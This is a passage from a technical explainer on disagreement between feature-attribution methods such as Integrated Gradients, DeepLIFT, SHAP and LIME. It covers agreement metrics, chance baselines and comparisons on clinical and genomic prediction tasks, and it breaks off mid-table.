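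DeepLIFT and IG give very different scores in networks that multiply units together, such as gated recurrent networks that read a series of vital signs. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with the function ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2). For a patient with x1 = 4 and x2 = 1, the output is 3. If the Rescale rule handles the ReLUs and the ordinary gradient handles the multiplication, each feature gets the full 3, for a total of 6. IG gives 1.875 to x1 and 1.125 to x2, which add up to 3.

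## How disagreement between explanations is measured

Comparing attribution methods over dozens of columns and hundreds of patients requires a summary metric, and the same two explanations can look similar or very different depending on which metric is used. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) bases its metrics on what people who use attributions pay attention to.

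### What practitioners count as disagreement

In interviews with 25 data scientists from US technology and financial companies, 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction. Twenty-one (84%) said they had often run into disagreement between the explanations.

Twenty-one of them called the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, the most critical piece of information in an explanation. Nineteen paid attention to whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, and 18 to the order of the top features. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

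Almost nobody compared the scores themselves. Twenty-four of the 25 considered scores from different methods not directly comparable, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up a predicted probability. This objection is fair for LIME and SHAP but weaker for IG, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, which divide the same total if the analyst gives them the same baseline and output scale.

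### Six metrics and one patient

Suppose two methods explain the same high predicted risk of death, and each lists its five largest scores by absolute size:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lactate + | lactate + |
| 2 | age + | oxygen saturation − |
| 3 | oxygen saturation − | age + |
| 4 | heart rate + | sodium − |
| 5 | creatinine + | heart rate − |

Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two lists have in common:

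feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

The lists share lactate, age, oxygen saturation and heart rate, so feature agreement is 4/5 = 0.8. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods give it the same sign. The signs for heart rate differ, which leaves 3/5 = 0.6. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Only lactate does, so rank agreement is 1/5 = 0.2. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign, and is also 0.2.

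The other two metrics apply to a set of features that the user chooses. For the four shared features, method A's order is lactate, age, oxygen saturation, heart rate, and method B's order swaps the middle two. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / [n(n² − 1)]

which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 for these n = 4 features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Four features form six pairs, and the methods disagree only about age and oxygen saturation, so the result is 5/6 = 0.83.

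Rank agreement is so low because it counts only features with exactly the same rank in both lists. Krishna and colleagues later added a less strict version, weighted rank agreement, in which each shared feature counts as 1 − d/k, where d is the difference between its two ranks. Lactate counts as 1 and the other three shared features as 0.8 each, so the score is 3.4/5 = 0.68. The same two lists can therefore score from 0.2 to 0.83, depending on the measure.

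### What chance alone would produce

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated rankings would score. If two methods ranked d features at random, each feature in one top-k list would have a k/d chance of being in the other, so the expected feature agreement is k/d. For top-five lists, this is about 0.71 with seven features and 0.10 with 50.

Random rank agreement is lower, with an expected value of 1/d for every k, because the feature in any given position of one list has a probability of 1/d of taking the same position in the other. If the signs were also random, with positive and negative equally likely, expected sign agreement and signed rank agreement would be half of expected feature agreement and rank agreement, respectively.

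| Metric | Example patient | Chance, 7 features | Chance, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Sign agreement | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With seven features, any two top-five lists share at least three, and two random lists have a feature agreement of 0.8 or more about 52% of the time. With 50 features, this happens for about one in 9,400 random pairs. Rank correlation averages zero for random rankings, but it varies widely when the lists are short. Of the 24 possible orders of four features, four give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random order would reach the example patient's value one time in six.

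Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects overlap for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

For the example patient, this gives (0.8 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71) = 0.30 if the table has seven features, and 0.78 if it has 50. A score of 0 means the lists agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they are identical. Two methods that explain the same model should agree more than chance predicts, so a score above 0 does not by itself show strong agreement.

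### Results on COMPAS and German Credit

Krishna and colleagues applied their metrics to two tabular datasets, neither of them medical. COMPAS has seven features on criminal defendants, including age, prior offences and length of stay in jail. The models predicted whether a commercial algorithm had rated each defendant at high risk of reoffending. German Credit has 20 features on loan applicants, and the models predicted credit risk. They published first results in 2022 and a journal version in 2024.

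The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers on each dataset. None was very accurate. The neural network correctly classified 73% of test cases in COMPAS and 64% in German Credit.

They then compared six methods on 1,198 defendants and 200 loan applicants. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. They did not test DeepLIFT. Only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain the tree models. If a method needed samples or integration steps, they added more until the explanations stopped changing much, so random error is unlikely to account for most of the disagreement.

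On every metric and for every list length, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG. Each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, as in the example of the two investments, so much of this disagreement is about what to measure. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct. Different baselines add to the conflict because they compare the patient with different people.

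Other pairs of methods also disagreed. For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that features ranked higher by one method tended to be ranked lower by the other.

On COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other metrics. These two metrics also have the highest chance levels when the lists contain five of seven features, so their higher values are not evidence that methods agree more about which features are in the top five than about their order. Rank agreement fell as the lists grew longer. Its chance level does not depend on list length, so the fall means that the methods matched more often in the first positions than in later ones.

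It is unclear how much the number of features affects disagreement. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has 7, and the team suggested that more features allow more possible orders. But the rank agreement expected by chance also falls from 0.14 with 7 features to 0.05 with 20, so some decline would occur even if the methods disagreed no more. The journal version adds two larger tables, the largest with 128 features, and compares all four tables on rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features, except that LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest table.

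More complex models seemed to produce more disagreement. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression on both tables, while the random forest and boosted trees had similar levels. This fits the mathematics, since a linear model has no interactions for the methods to split differently. But with only two tables and four models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of other differences between the models.

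The team also tested a text classifier and an image classifier. On text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 over segments, while the rank correlation between IG and SmoothGrad over pixels was 0.001.

### How people resolved the conflicts

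In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. Thirteen worked in academia and 12 in industry, and 20 had used explanation methods in their work. For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad found at least some agreement, and everyone who compared it with IG found at least some disagreement.

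The researchers then asked participants which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases, they answered "it depends". In the rest, KernelSHAP was a favourite, often because participants thought it worked better for tables or knew it better. Those who chose IG mostly cited the paper behind it. Others picked the explanation that matched their intuition about reoffending, although an explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the model.

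Participants also described how they resolve such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who answered, seven (50%) made what the researchers called arbitrary decisions, such as "picking their favorite algorithm", five (36%) did not know or had no way of resolving them, and two (14%) would use a measure such as faithfulness. The first two groups make up 86% of the answers, but that is only 12 people. This is good evidence that some experienced users have no method for resolving disagreement, but a poor estimate of how common this is, and it doesn't cover clinicians. The researchers advise deciding what the explanation is for and then choosing the method that best meets that goal.

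### Near-ties

Small differences in scores can cause large changes in rank agreement. Suppose method A gives age 0.081 and oxygen saturation −0.079, and method B gives them 0.078 and −0.080. The scores are nearly the same, but the two features swap ranks, which lowers the example patient's rank agreement from 0.6 to 0.2.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) uses a seven-word film review to show that two measures of agreement can give very different results. Two explanation methods both give the word "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. They score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Kendall's coefficient, which compares how many pairs of words the methods rank in the same order with how many they rank in the opposite order, is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

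They argue for Pearson's correlation on these grounds, and it was higher than Kendall's coefficient in their 2022 experiments on text models. For one recurrent network, DeepLIFT and IG had a Kendall coefficient of 0.43 and a Pearson correlation of 0.64. But the two coefficients are on different scales. If the scores were normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of 0.64 would correspond to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.44, so the gap may not be due to near-ties. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tried Kendall, Spearman and Pearson coefficients on text models in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* and got similar results with all three. One very large score can also dominate Pearson's correlation. If two methods both gave lactate a very large score but ranked the other features in opposite orders, their correlation could still be close to 1, so a high value wouldn't assure a doctor that the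 methods agree on the top five features.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement within a single method. It reran SHAP five times on the same trained models, each time with a new sample of 100 baseline rows, and compared the differences between runs with benchmarks from random simulations. The simulation for scores divides a fixed total among the features at random, and the one for rankings shuffles a common order by a set amount.

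Almost no pair of runs exceeded the benchmark when disagreement was measured as the straight-line distance between the scores. When it was measured by overlap of the top three features, 30% of comparisons exceeded the benchmark on a diabetes table with eight features and 28% did on German Credit, both with a transformer, a type of neural network. The leading feature stayed in first place in about 96% to 97% of runs on these tables, so most of the changes were lower in the ranking. It stayed first in only 70% of runs on a larger credit table.

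The contrast depends partly on the benchmarks. The distance benchmark uses the same total of 0.4 for every person, so someone whose scores are all small can stay below it even if the order of those scores changes completely. Hwang and colleagues describe the benchmarks as pragmatic yardsticks and recommend reporting several runs instead of one.

A chart could also mark features whose scores are too close to rank reliably. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests for whether the top k features, or their order, would stay the same if a method such as KernelSHAP or LIME took unlimited samples. The tests compare the gaps between scores with their sampling error. They don't show whether a gap is large enough to matter, since even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough samples. They also don't help with IG or DeepLIFT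 on a fixed baseline, because these methods can produce near-ties without any sampling error.

### Columns that carry the same information

Feature agreement treats every column as a separate feature. Suppose one method's top five features are lactate, age, oxygen saturation, heart rate and creatinine, and another's are lactate, age, minimum oxygen saturation, maximum heart rate and sodium. The lists share two of five column names, so feature agreement is 0.4. If the analyst treats the two oxygen saturation columns as the same feature, and does the same for heart rate, the lists share four of five and agreement is 0.8.

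Brankovic and colleagues grouped such columns by vital sign. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) offers a more general solution that uses the data. The analyst sets a similarity threshold, such as a correlation of 0.9, and pairs unmatched features from the two lists whose similarity exceeds it. Each feature can have only one partner, so if the second list had both minimum and mean oxygen saturation, only one could match the single oxygen column in the first.

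Pairing also makes chance matches more likely, so the expected value k/d no longer applies. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate the new value by drawing many random lists from the same table and applying the same pairing rule. The result still depends on the threshold. The model may also use two highly correlated columns differently, so the analyst should check the signs of paired features.

### Averages over patients

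Two methods can produce identical global attributions and still disagree about every patient. Suppose method A gives lactate 0.3 and age 0.1 for one patient, and lactate 0.1 and age 0.3 for another. Method B gives the same scores with the two patients swapped. Averaged over both patients, each feature has a global attribution of 0.2 under either method, but for each patient the two methods rank different features first.

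Averages of absolute scores can also hide disagreement about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If one method gave heart rate a score of +0.2 for every patient and the other gave it −0.2, the global charts would show the same importance for heart rate.

Conversely, global explanations can conflict more than those for subgroups. *GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts between global methods to interactions and dependence between features. It divides the data into regions where these effects have less influence, and the explanations agree better within each region.

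Averaging the agreement metric causes a similar problem. A mean feature agreement of 0.8 could come from patients who all have 0.8, or from 80% of patients whose lists contain the same features and 20% whose lists have none in common. Only in the second case is there a group of patients for whom the choice of method changes the whole explanation. The distribution of agreement across patients distinguishes the two cases. Krishna and colleagues found the negative rank correlations on COMPAS by looking at this kind of distribution.

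### Ranks without sizes

Two explanations can also rank the features identically and still give a doctor different impressions. Suppose a patient's risk is 33 percentage points above the baseline. Method A attributes 30 points to lactate, 2 to age and 1 to heart rate, while method B attributes 12, 11 and 10. All six metrics equal 1, yet lactate accounts for 91% of the increase according to method A and 36% according to method B.

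Pearson's correlation is 0.88 here, so it also doesn't reflect most of the difference. A more direct measure is how much credit would have to move between features to turn one explanation into the other. Here it is 18 of the 33 points, all from lactate to the other two features. This measure only makes sense if both methods divide the same total.

### Agreement between related methods

High agreement may only mean that two methods have similar formulas. In their 2022 experiments on a transformer for text, Neely and colleagues found average Kendall coefficients of 0.45 to 0.60 between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, and 0.39 to 0.55 between IG and GradientSHAP. The coefficients between DeepLIFT and IG were only 0.05 to 0.22. A vote among these four methods would often split evenly, with DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on one side and IG and GradientSHAP on the other. Adding another variant of IG would break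 the tie without adding independent evidence. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, argues that without an external standard of correctness, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

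## What comparisons on health data have found

In separate 2023 papers, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues and Brankovic, Cook and colleagues studied the same two prediction problems at hospitals in Queensland, Australia. The first was to predict whether an adult on a ward would trigger a red flag, an alert for deterioration, within the next eight hours, using vital signs, values derived from them, age, gender and length of stay. The second was to predict whether a child would return as an inpatient within 30 days of discharge, using demographics, earlier hospital stays, medication and pathology tests.

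Brankovic, Huang and colleagues used SHAP to explain boosted trees and deep Taylor decomposition to explain a convolutional neural network, and compared the results with the weights of a logistic regression. Agreement between the global attributions was poor to moderate. For readmission, the number of previous inpatient stays ranked first in all three models, but SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition shared no other top-five feature. For ward deterioration, length of stay ranked first and oxygen saturation second in both SHAP and the logistic regression. In deep Taylor decomposition, level of consciousness ranked first and length of stay was not in the top five.

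These comparisons changed the method and the model together, unlike those of Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, who used boosted trees and a dense network. We can roughly separate the effects of method and model using the top-five feature lists in the two papers. The table shows the feature agreement between those lists. The dense network's lists come from the first of five training runs.

| Lists compared | What differs | Ward deterioration | Readmission |
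|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on boosted trees, deep Taylor on a convolutional network | method and model | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SHAP on boosted trees, deep Taylor on a dense network | method and model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| SHAP on boosted trees, SHAP on a dense network | model | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| SHAP and deep Taylor on the same dense network | method | 1.0 | 0.6 |

On the ward data, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition selected the same five features when explaining the same network, but SHAP ranked oxygen saturation first and deep Taylor decomposition ranked the number of recorded vital signs first. Much of the mismatch with the convolutional network therefore probably came from the models. This comparison is imperfect because the type of network changed and the two sets of readmission data came from different years.

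For readmission, changing the method and changing the model each replaced two of the five features. One of the replacements between models was trivial, because the boosted trees used length of stay and the dense network used its square. Counting those two columns as one feature raises agreement between the models to 0.8.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues chose not to use rank agreement because their clinical collaborator advised that vital signs depend on each other too much for their exact ranks to be very informative.

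### Agreement for individual patients

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues also compared local attributions, using only patients whose outcome the models predicted correctly. They report that, for deterioration, the methods agreed on the top feature in 84% of cases, on the top two (in either order) in 20%, and on the top three in less than 3%. For readmission, the methods agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%.

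Part of this steep drop comes from the measure, which counts a case only if the whole set is the same. Two three-feature lists that share two features have a feature agreement of 0.67, but here they count as a mismatch. In a table with 30 columns, two random three-feature lists would match exactly only about once in 4,060 pairs. The methods rarely gave a doctor the same three reasons for a prediction, but their lists could still have overlapped a lot.

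It is unclear which pairs of explanations the 84% averages over. SHAP on the boosted trees ranked an administrative feature, such as length of stay, first for 37% of patients, while deep Taylor decomposition on the network did so for 2.7%. If these were the same patients, the two explanations could share a top feature for at most 66% of them. The average therefore probably includes pairs that were more alike, perhaps from repeated runs of one model. The researchers also report 82% agreement when they treated all columns derived from one vital sign as the same feature. This looser rule should give at least as much agreement as requiring exact names to match, so one of the two figures may be wrong, or they may cover different cases.

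Signs were more consistent for important features than for unimportant ones. With SHAP on both models over five runs, sign agreement in the deterioration data was 0.99 for the top feature, 0.86 for the top five and 0.58 for all features. The figures for readmission were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.41. The 0.41 is below the 0.5 expected from random signs, possibly because some features had a score of exactly zero in one explanation but not in the other.

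### Explanations and recorded alarms

The ward data recorded which measurement set off each alarm, which few health datasets do. For every correctly predicted alarm, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues checked whether the top feature was that measurement or a column derived from it. SHAP on the boosted trees matched in 48% of cases, SHAP on the network in 69%, and deep Taylor decomposition on the network in 73%.

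Nearly all of this difference comes from administrative features, which can never match an alarm because information such as length of hospital stay doesn't trigger one. SHAP ranked an administrative feature first in 37% of cases on the boosted trees and 13% on the network, compared with 2.7% for deep Taylor decomposition. When the researchers left these cases out, each of the three combinations matched in 75% to 80% of the rest. The network's explanations ranked a vital sign first more often than those of the boosted trees, but when they did, they were about as likely to match the alarm.

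A match with the alarm does not show that an attribution describes the model correctly. The alarm records what happened to the patient up to eight hours after the prediction. The model calculated the risk from earlier values and could have predicted a low-oxygen alarm from length of stay or the number of measurements. An attribution that correctly showed the model relying on length of stay would then count as a mismatch.

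A rule that always named the vital sign closest to its alarm limit might also match often, without using the model at all. If most alarms were for low oxygen, even naming oxygen saturation for every patient would score well. The published match rates come without a benchmark of this kind.

The comparison does test whether an explanation points staff towards the problem that follows, and a match rate of about three quarters is encouraging in that respect. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues suggest that even an explanation that is right half the time could help a clinician who knows little about the patient. However, their evidence comes from one hospital and covers only alarms that the models predicted correctly, while staff would also see explanations for false alarms.

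### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Neither of the Australian studies used IG or DeepLIFT, and few studies of clinical data have used both. Comparisons of explanations of any kind are fairly new in medicine. Zihni, Madai and colleagues (2020) believed that their study, *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support*, was the first such comparison of boosted trees and neural networks with logistic regression.

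*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* lists only four earlier benchmarks of explanation methods on clinical tasks. One is by Brankovic and colleagues, and another is a 2022 evaluation by Meng and colleagues of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. According to the guide, none of the four compared explanation methods across both several models and several tasks.

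The guide's researchers did this in 2026, also on MIMIC-IV. The three tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, from diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time. For each task, they trained a recurrent network, a transformer and a hybrid of the two. They applied six attribution methods, including IG, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP, to about 1,000 randomly chosen cases.

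One comparison measured faithfulness instead of agreement between methods, by removing features that a method ranked as relevant or irrelevant and recording how far the predicted probability fell. Integrated Gradients did better than DeepLIFT in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. It also did better than a random ranking in all nine, while DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking in three. Those three all involved models with attention, which lets a network give some parts of a patient's record more weight than others.

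These results rule out near-identical rankings by DeepLIFT and IG in the three cases where DeepLIFT did worse than chance. If the rankings had been nearly identical, the researchers would have removed almost the same features and recorded almost the same fall. The difference is consistent with how the two methods diverge in networks that multiply units together, as attention does. The results do not give a rate of agreement.

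The transformer predicted length of stay with an accuracy of 24%, against 58% or more for the other two models, which limits what we can learn from its explanations. Long computing times may help to explain why such comparisons are rare. The researchers estimated that KernelSHAP would need 300 hours to explain all 137,778 mortality cases and that LIME would need 64 hours.

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, used a far wider table, with a row for each person and a column for each of more than half a million genetic variants. They trained a feed-forward network to predict height, using data from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. They then explained the same network with the plain gradient, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and IG, so only the method varied. The baseline was the most common genotype for each variant.

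Nobody knows exactly which real variants influence height, so Reynolds and Pan added 400 artificial ones with known relationships to it. A quarter were additive, meaning each copy of the variant has the same effect. Another quarter were dominant, where one copy has the full effect, and another quarter were recessive, where there is an effect only with two copies. The rest interacted in pairs. Recall is the share of these artificial variants that a method placed in its top 1%.

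To estimate precision, the researchers trained a second network on the real variants and an equal number of shuffled decoys. They used the number of decoys that ranked in the top 1% to estimate how many of the real variants in that group were false finds. To measure variability, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by its mean.

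| Measure | Gradient | GradientSHAP | DeepLIFT | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, additive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall, dominant | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Recall, recessive | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Recall, interacting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Variability, median | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

DeepLIFT, IG and GradientSHAP give almost the same results here. A nearly linear network would explain this, because methods that share a baseline then give the same scores. However, even equal results would not prove that the methods rank the features identically.

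The gradient probably has better recall for dominant variants because, unlike the other three methods, it doesn't multiply by the difference between a person's genotype and the baseline. That difference is zero for anyone with the most common genotype, so the other methods give them a score of zero for that variant. Only 10% to 14% of people carried the artificial dominant variants, so the average scores were low even if the network relied on those variants heavily. When Reynolds and Pan averaged the scores over noisy copies of each person's data, IG's recall for dominant variants rose from 0.39 to 0.99. This supports the explanation, because the noise moves everyone away from the baseline.

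The gradient also varied least across retrained networks, but this may depend on dividing the variability by the mean. A supplementary table's caption gives the opposite order, apparently for variability on the original scale. It is also unclear how well these results apply to hospital tables, which mix numeric and categorical variables and have many values missing for clinical reasons.

### Almost no agreement on diabetes

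Attribution methods can disagree even when a model has few features. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) trained one model, an ensemble of a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM, on only 12 features from a merged table of 100,000 clinical records and 253,680 responses to a US telephone survey. They then compared global feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much the model's performance falls.

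The paper's introduction gives 0.11 as the highest rank correlation between any two methods, but its abstract gives 0.24 for SHAP and LIME. The ranks in its table confirm the 0.11, which is for SHAP and LIME, and give −0.30 for LIME and permutation importance and −0.45 for SHAP and permutation importance. The paper's p-values also fit these three correlations. With 12 features, a correlation has to be above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 to be statistically significant, so none of the three is distinguishable from what random rankings could produce.

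Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods share, is no better. The top-five lists of SHAP and LIME share two features, age and HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months). Their agreement is therefore 0.4, about the same as the average of 0.42 for two random five-feature lists drawn from 12 features. SHAP and permutation importance share only body mass index.

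Part of this disagreement comes from how Kishore and Navaneethan built the table. The telephone survey did not measure HbA1c or blood glucose, so they filled in the median for about 72% of rows. Shuffling a column in which most values are the same hardly affects the model's performance. HbA1c therefore ranks seventh by permutation importance, although it ranks first by LIME.

The rankings differ most for high blood pressure, which comes first under SHAP and last under permutation importance. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute its SHAP score to interactions with high cholesterol and diagnosed hypertension. They argue that when they shuffle the blood pressure column, the model can recover much of the lost information from these related columns.

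Permutation importance also measures a feature's effect on model performance instead of its contribution to individual predictions, so the low correlation between SHAP and LIME is better evidence that attribution methods disagree. The LIME ranking came from only 150 people, so sampling may have lowered the correlation somewhat.

### Strong agreement in intensive care

Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, reached nearly the opposite result with 16 variables. They used four intensive care databases: MIMIC-IV, the multi-hospital eICU from the United States, AmsterdamUMCdb from the Netherlands and HiRID from Switzerland. One LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a patient's measurements hour by hour, predicted death in intensive care, and another predicted discharge within 48 hours.

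They explained the predictions with IG, SHAP and occlusion, which replaces one variable at a time with a typical value and measures how much the prediction changes. They describe agreement between the three methods as strong for all the mortality models and every discharge model except eICU's. They give no overall coefficient, so their result is not directly comparable with the diabetes study's 0.11.

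No input had much effect on the eICU discharge model's output. The methods still agreed that the most important inputs were mean blood pressure, other illnesses, age and level of consciousness. They disagreed about the least important inputs, and the researchers warn against relying on their detailed order.

Several choices in the study made agreement more likely. The researchers compared each patient with a typical patient from the same database rather than with a row of zeros, and they explained only models that performed well after local training. For mortality, they explained the last 48 hours of the stay, when the signs of approaching death are often clear. In one patient with a predicted risk of 95%, mean arterial pressure had fallen from 75 to 52 mmHg, well below the usual target of 65.

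The researchers retrained the networks on each database, so the models differed as well as the attribution methods. The Amsterdam mortality model relied most on mean blood pressure, eICU's on type of admission, and HiRID's on level of consciousness. Some of this contrast comes from the data, because HiRID does not record the type of admission. Every HiRID patient therefore had the same value in that column, and it could not contribute to differences between patients.

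Pardo and colleagues treat agreement as a check on internal consistency and not as proof that the explanations are faithful.

### Doctors' rankings of stroke features

In 2025, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia compared nine explanation methods on stroke prediction and asked three doctors to rank the same features. Their models included decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and logistic regression. Santana-Velásquez and colleagues report that SHAP's feature rankings for tree-based models had a negative rank correlation with the doctors' rankings. Surrogate trees, which are simple decision trees that imitate the original model, matched the doctors best, with a correlation of 0.62 to 0.63 for their local explanations.

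Two methods must rank features differently if one tends to agree with the doctors and the other tends to disagree with them. Yet SHAP did best in a test of the models themselves, in which performance fell fastest when the researchers removed the features that SHAP ranked highest.

These findings are compatible because the doctors ranked what they considered important for stroke, while SHAP scored what the models used. A model may rely on a column that doctors consider minor, or take the same information from a related column. Three doctors are too few for a precise estimate, particularly if they disagreed.

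### Why the results differ so much

The studies vary in almost every respect, as the table shows, so they cannot reveal how much each difference contributes.

| Study | Data and features | Models | Methods | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brankovic, Huang and colleagues | ward and readmission records | logistic regression, boosted trees, convolutional network | weights, SHAP, deep Taylor | both together | global feature agreement of 0.2 to 0.6 in the top five |
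| Brankovic, Cook and colleagues | ward and readmission records | logistic regression, boosted trees, dense network | weights, SHAP, deep Taylor | method and model | same local top feature in 84% and 55% of cases |
| *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* | diagnoses and laboratory results over time | recurrent network, transformer, hybrid | six, including IG and DeepLIFT | method and model | IG more faithful than DeepLIFT in 8 of 9 combinations |
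| Reynolds and Pan | over 500,000 genetic variants | feed-forward network | gradient, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, IG | method | nearly equal results for all but the gradient |
| Kishore and Navaneethan | 12 features, diabetes | tree ensemble | SHAP, LIME, permutation importance | method | global rank correlations of 0.11, −0.30 and −0.45 |
| Pardo and colleagues | 16 variables over 48 hours | LSTMs | IG, occlusion, SHAP | method and model | strong agreement except for one weakly reacting model |
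| Karagoz and colleagues | stroke records | trees, support vector machine, logistic regression | nine, including SHAP and LIME | method and model | correlation with doctors negative for SHAP on trees, 0.62 to 0.63 for surrogate trees |

The number of features by itself explains little of the disagreement between methods. The diabetes study had the fewest features and the lowest correlations, while IG and DeepLIFT gave nearly equal results on half a million genetic variants. Feature count mainly changes the level of agreement expected by chance, so a feature agreement of 0.4 in the diabetes study is weak evidence that the methods agree.

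How similar the methods are seems to matter more. IG, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP all measure contributions from a baseline, and Reynolds and Pan used the same baseline for all three. In the intensive care study, IG and occlusion also both compared the patient with typical values. The diabetes study used three methods that remove or alter features in different ways, on a table where most of the HbA1c and glucose values were constants.

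Attribution methods can agree more closely on global scores than on individual patients. On the ward data, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition had the same top five features for the dense network overall, but the top three features for individual patients rarely matched. In the diabetes study, the methods disagreed even when scores were averaged into global rankings.

Measured agreement also depends on the metric. In the Australian deterioration data, agreement is 84% when the comparison covers one feature and less than 3% when it covers three. Pardo and colleagues looked for agreement on the most influential variables, which is a much easier standard to meet than an identical set of three or a high rank correlation over every feature.

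A model's sensitivity to its inputs also matters, but low sensitivity does not by itself reorder the features. If every effect in a model were ten times smaller, the IG and SHAP scores would also be ten times smaller, and their order would not change. Near-ties are a more likely explanation for the disagreement about the minor variables in the eICU discharge model. They also fit the Australian finding that signs agreed almost perfectly for the leading feature and much less across the whole table.

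Near-ties cannot explain the diabetes result, however. Small changes in the SHAP scores could swap neighbouring features, because the scores decline gradually from 0.041 for high blood pressure to 0.010 for heart disease. But such swaps would barely affect the Pearson correlation between the SHAP and LIME scores, which is only about 0.18. LIME's score for heart disease is nearly three times SHAP's, and its score for high blood pressure is about half of SHAP's.

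## What it means for a feature to be absent

The methods in the diabetes study may disagree partly because they substitute different values for an absent feature. Many models need a number in every column, so "without lactate" has to mean "with some other lactate value". Every attribution method except the plain gradient compares the actual value with a substitute, and the choice of substitute alone can reverse a ranking.

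In the two-feature network from earlier, the patient (4, 1) has IG scores of (2.67, −0.67) against the baseline (0, 0), so x1 ranks first. The analyst could instead use the baseline (3.5, 0), which represents someone with nearly the same lactate who produces no urine. The network's output for this baseline is 2.5, and the outer ReLU stays active along the whole line to the patient, so the gradient is (1, −1) throughout. Multiplying the gradient by the feature differences of 0.5 and 1 gives IG scores of (0.5, −1). Now x2 ranks first, and the scores sum to −0.5 because the network's output is 0.5 lower for the patient than for the baseline.

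The new baseline, (3.5, 0), also makes the methods agree. IG and Shapley values differed with the baseline (0, 0) because the network's threshold lay between the baseline and the patient. With the new baseline, nothing crosses the threshold, so the network behaves linearly, and IG, both DeepLIFT rules and Shapley values all give (0.5, −1).

### A simulation with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that differing baselines cause most of the disagreement between attribution methods for neural networks. They sort the methods into four groups:

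| Group | Examples | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
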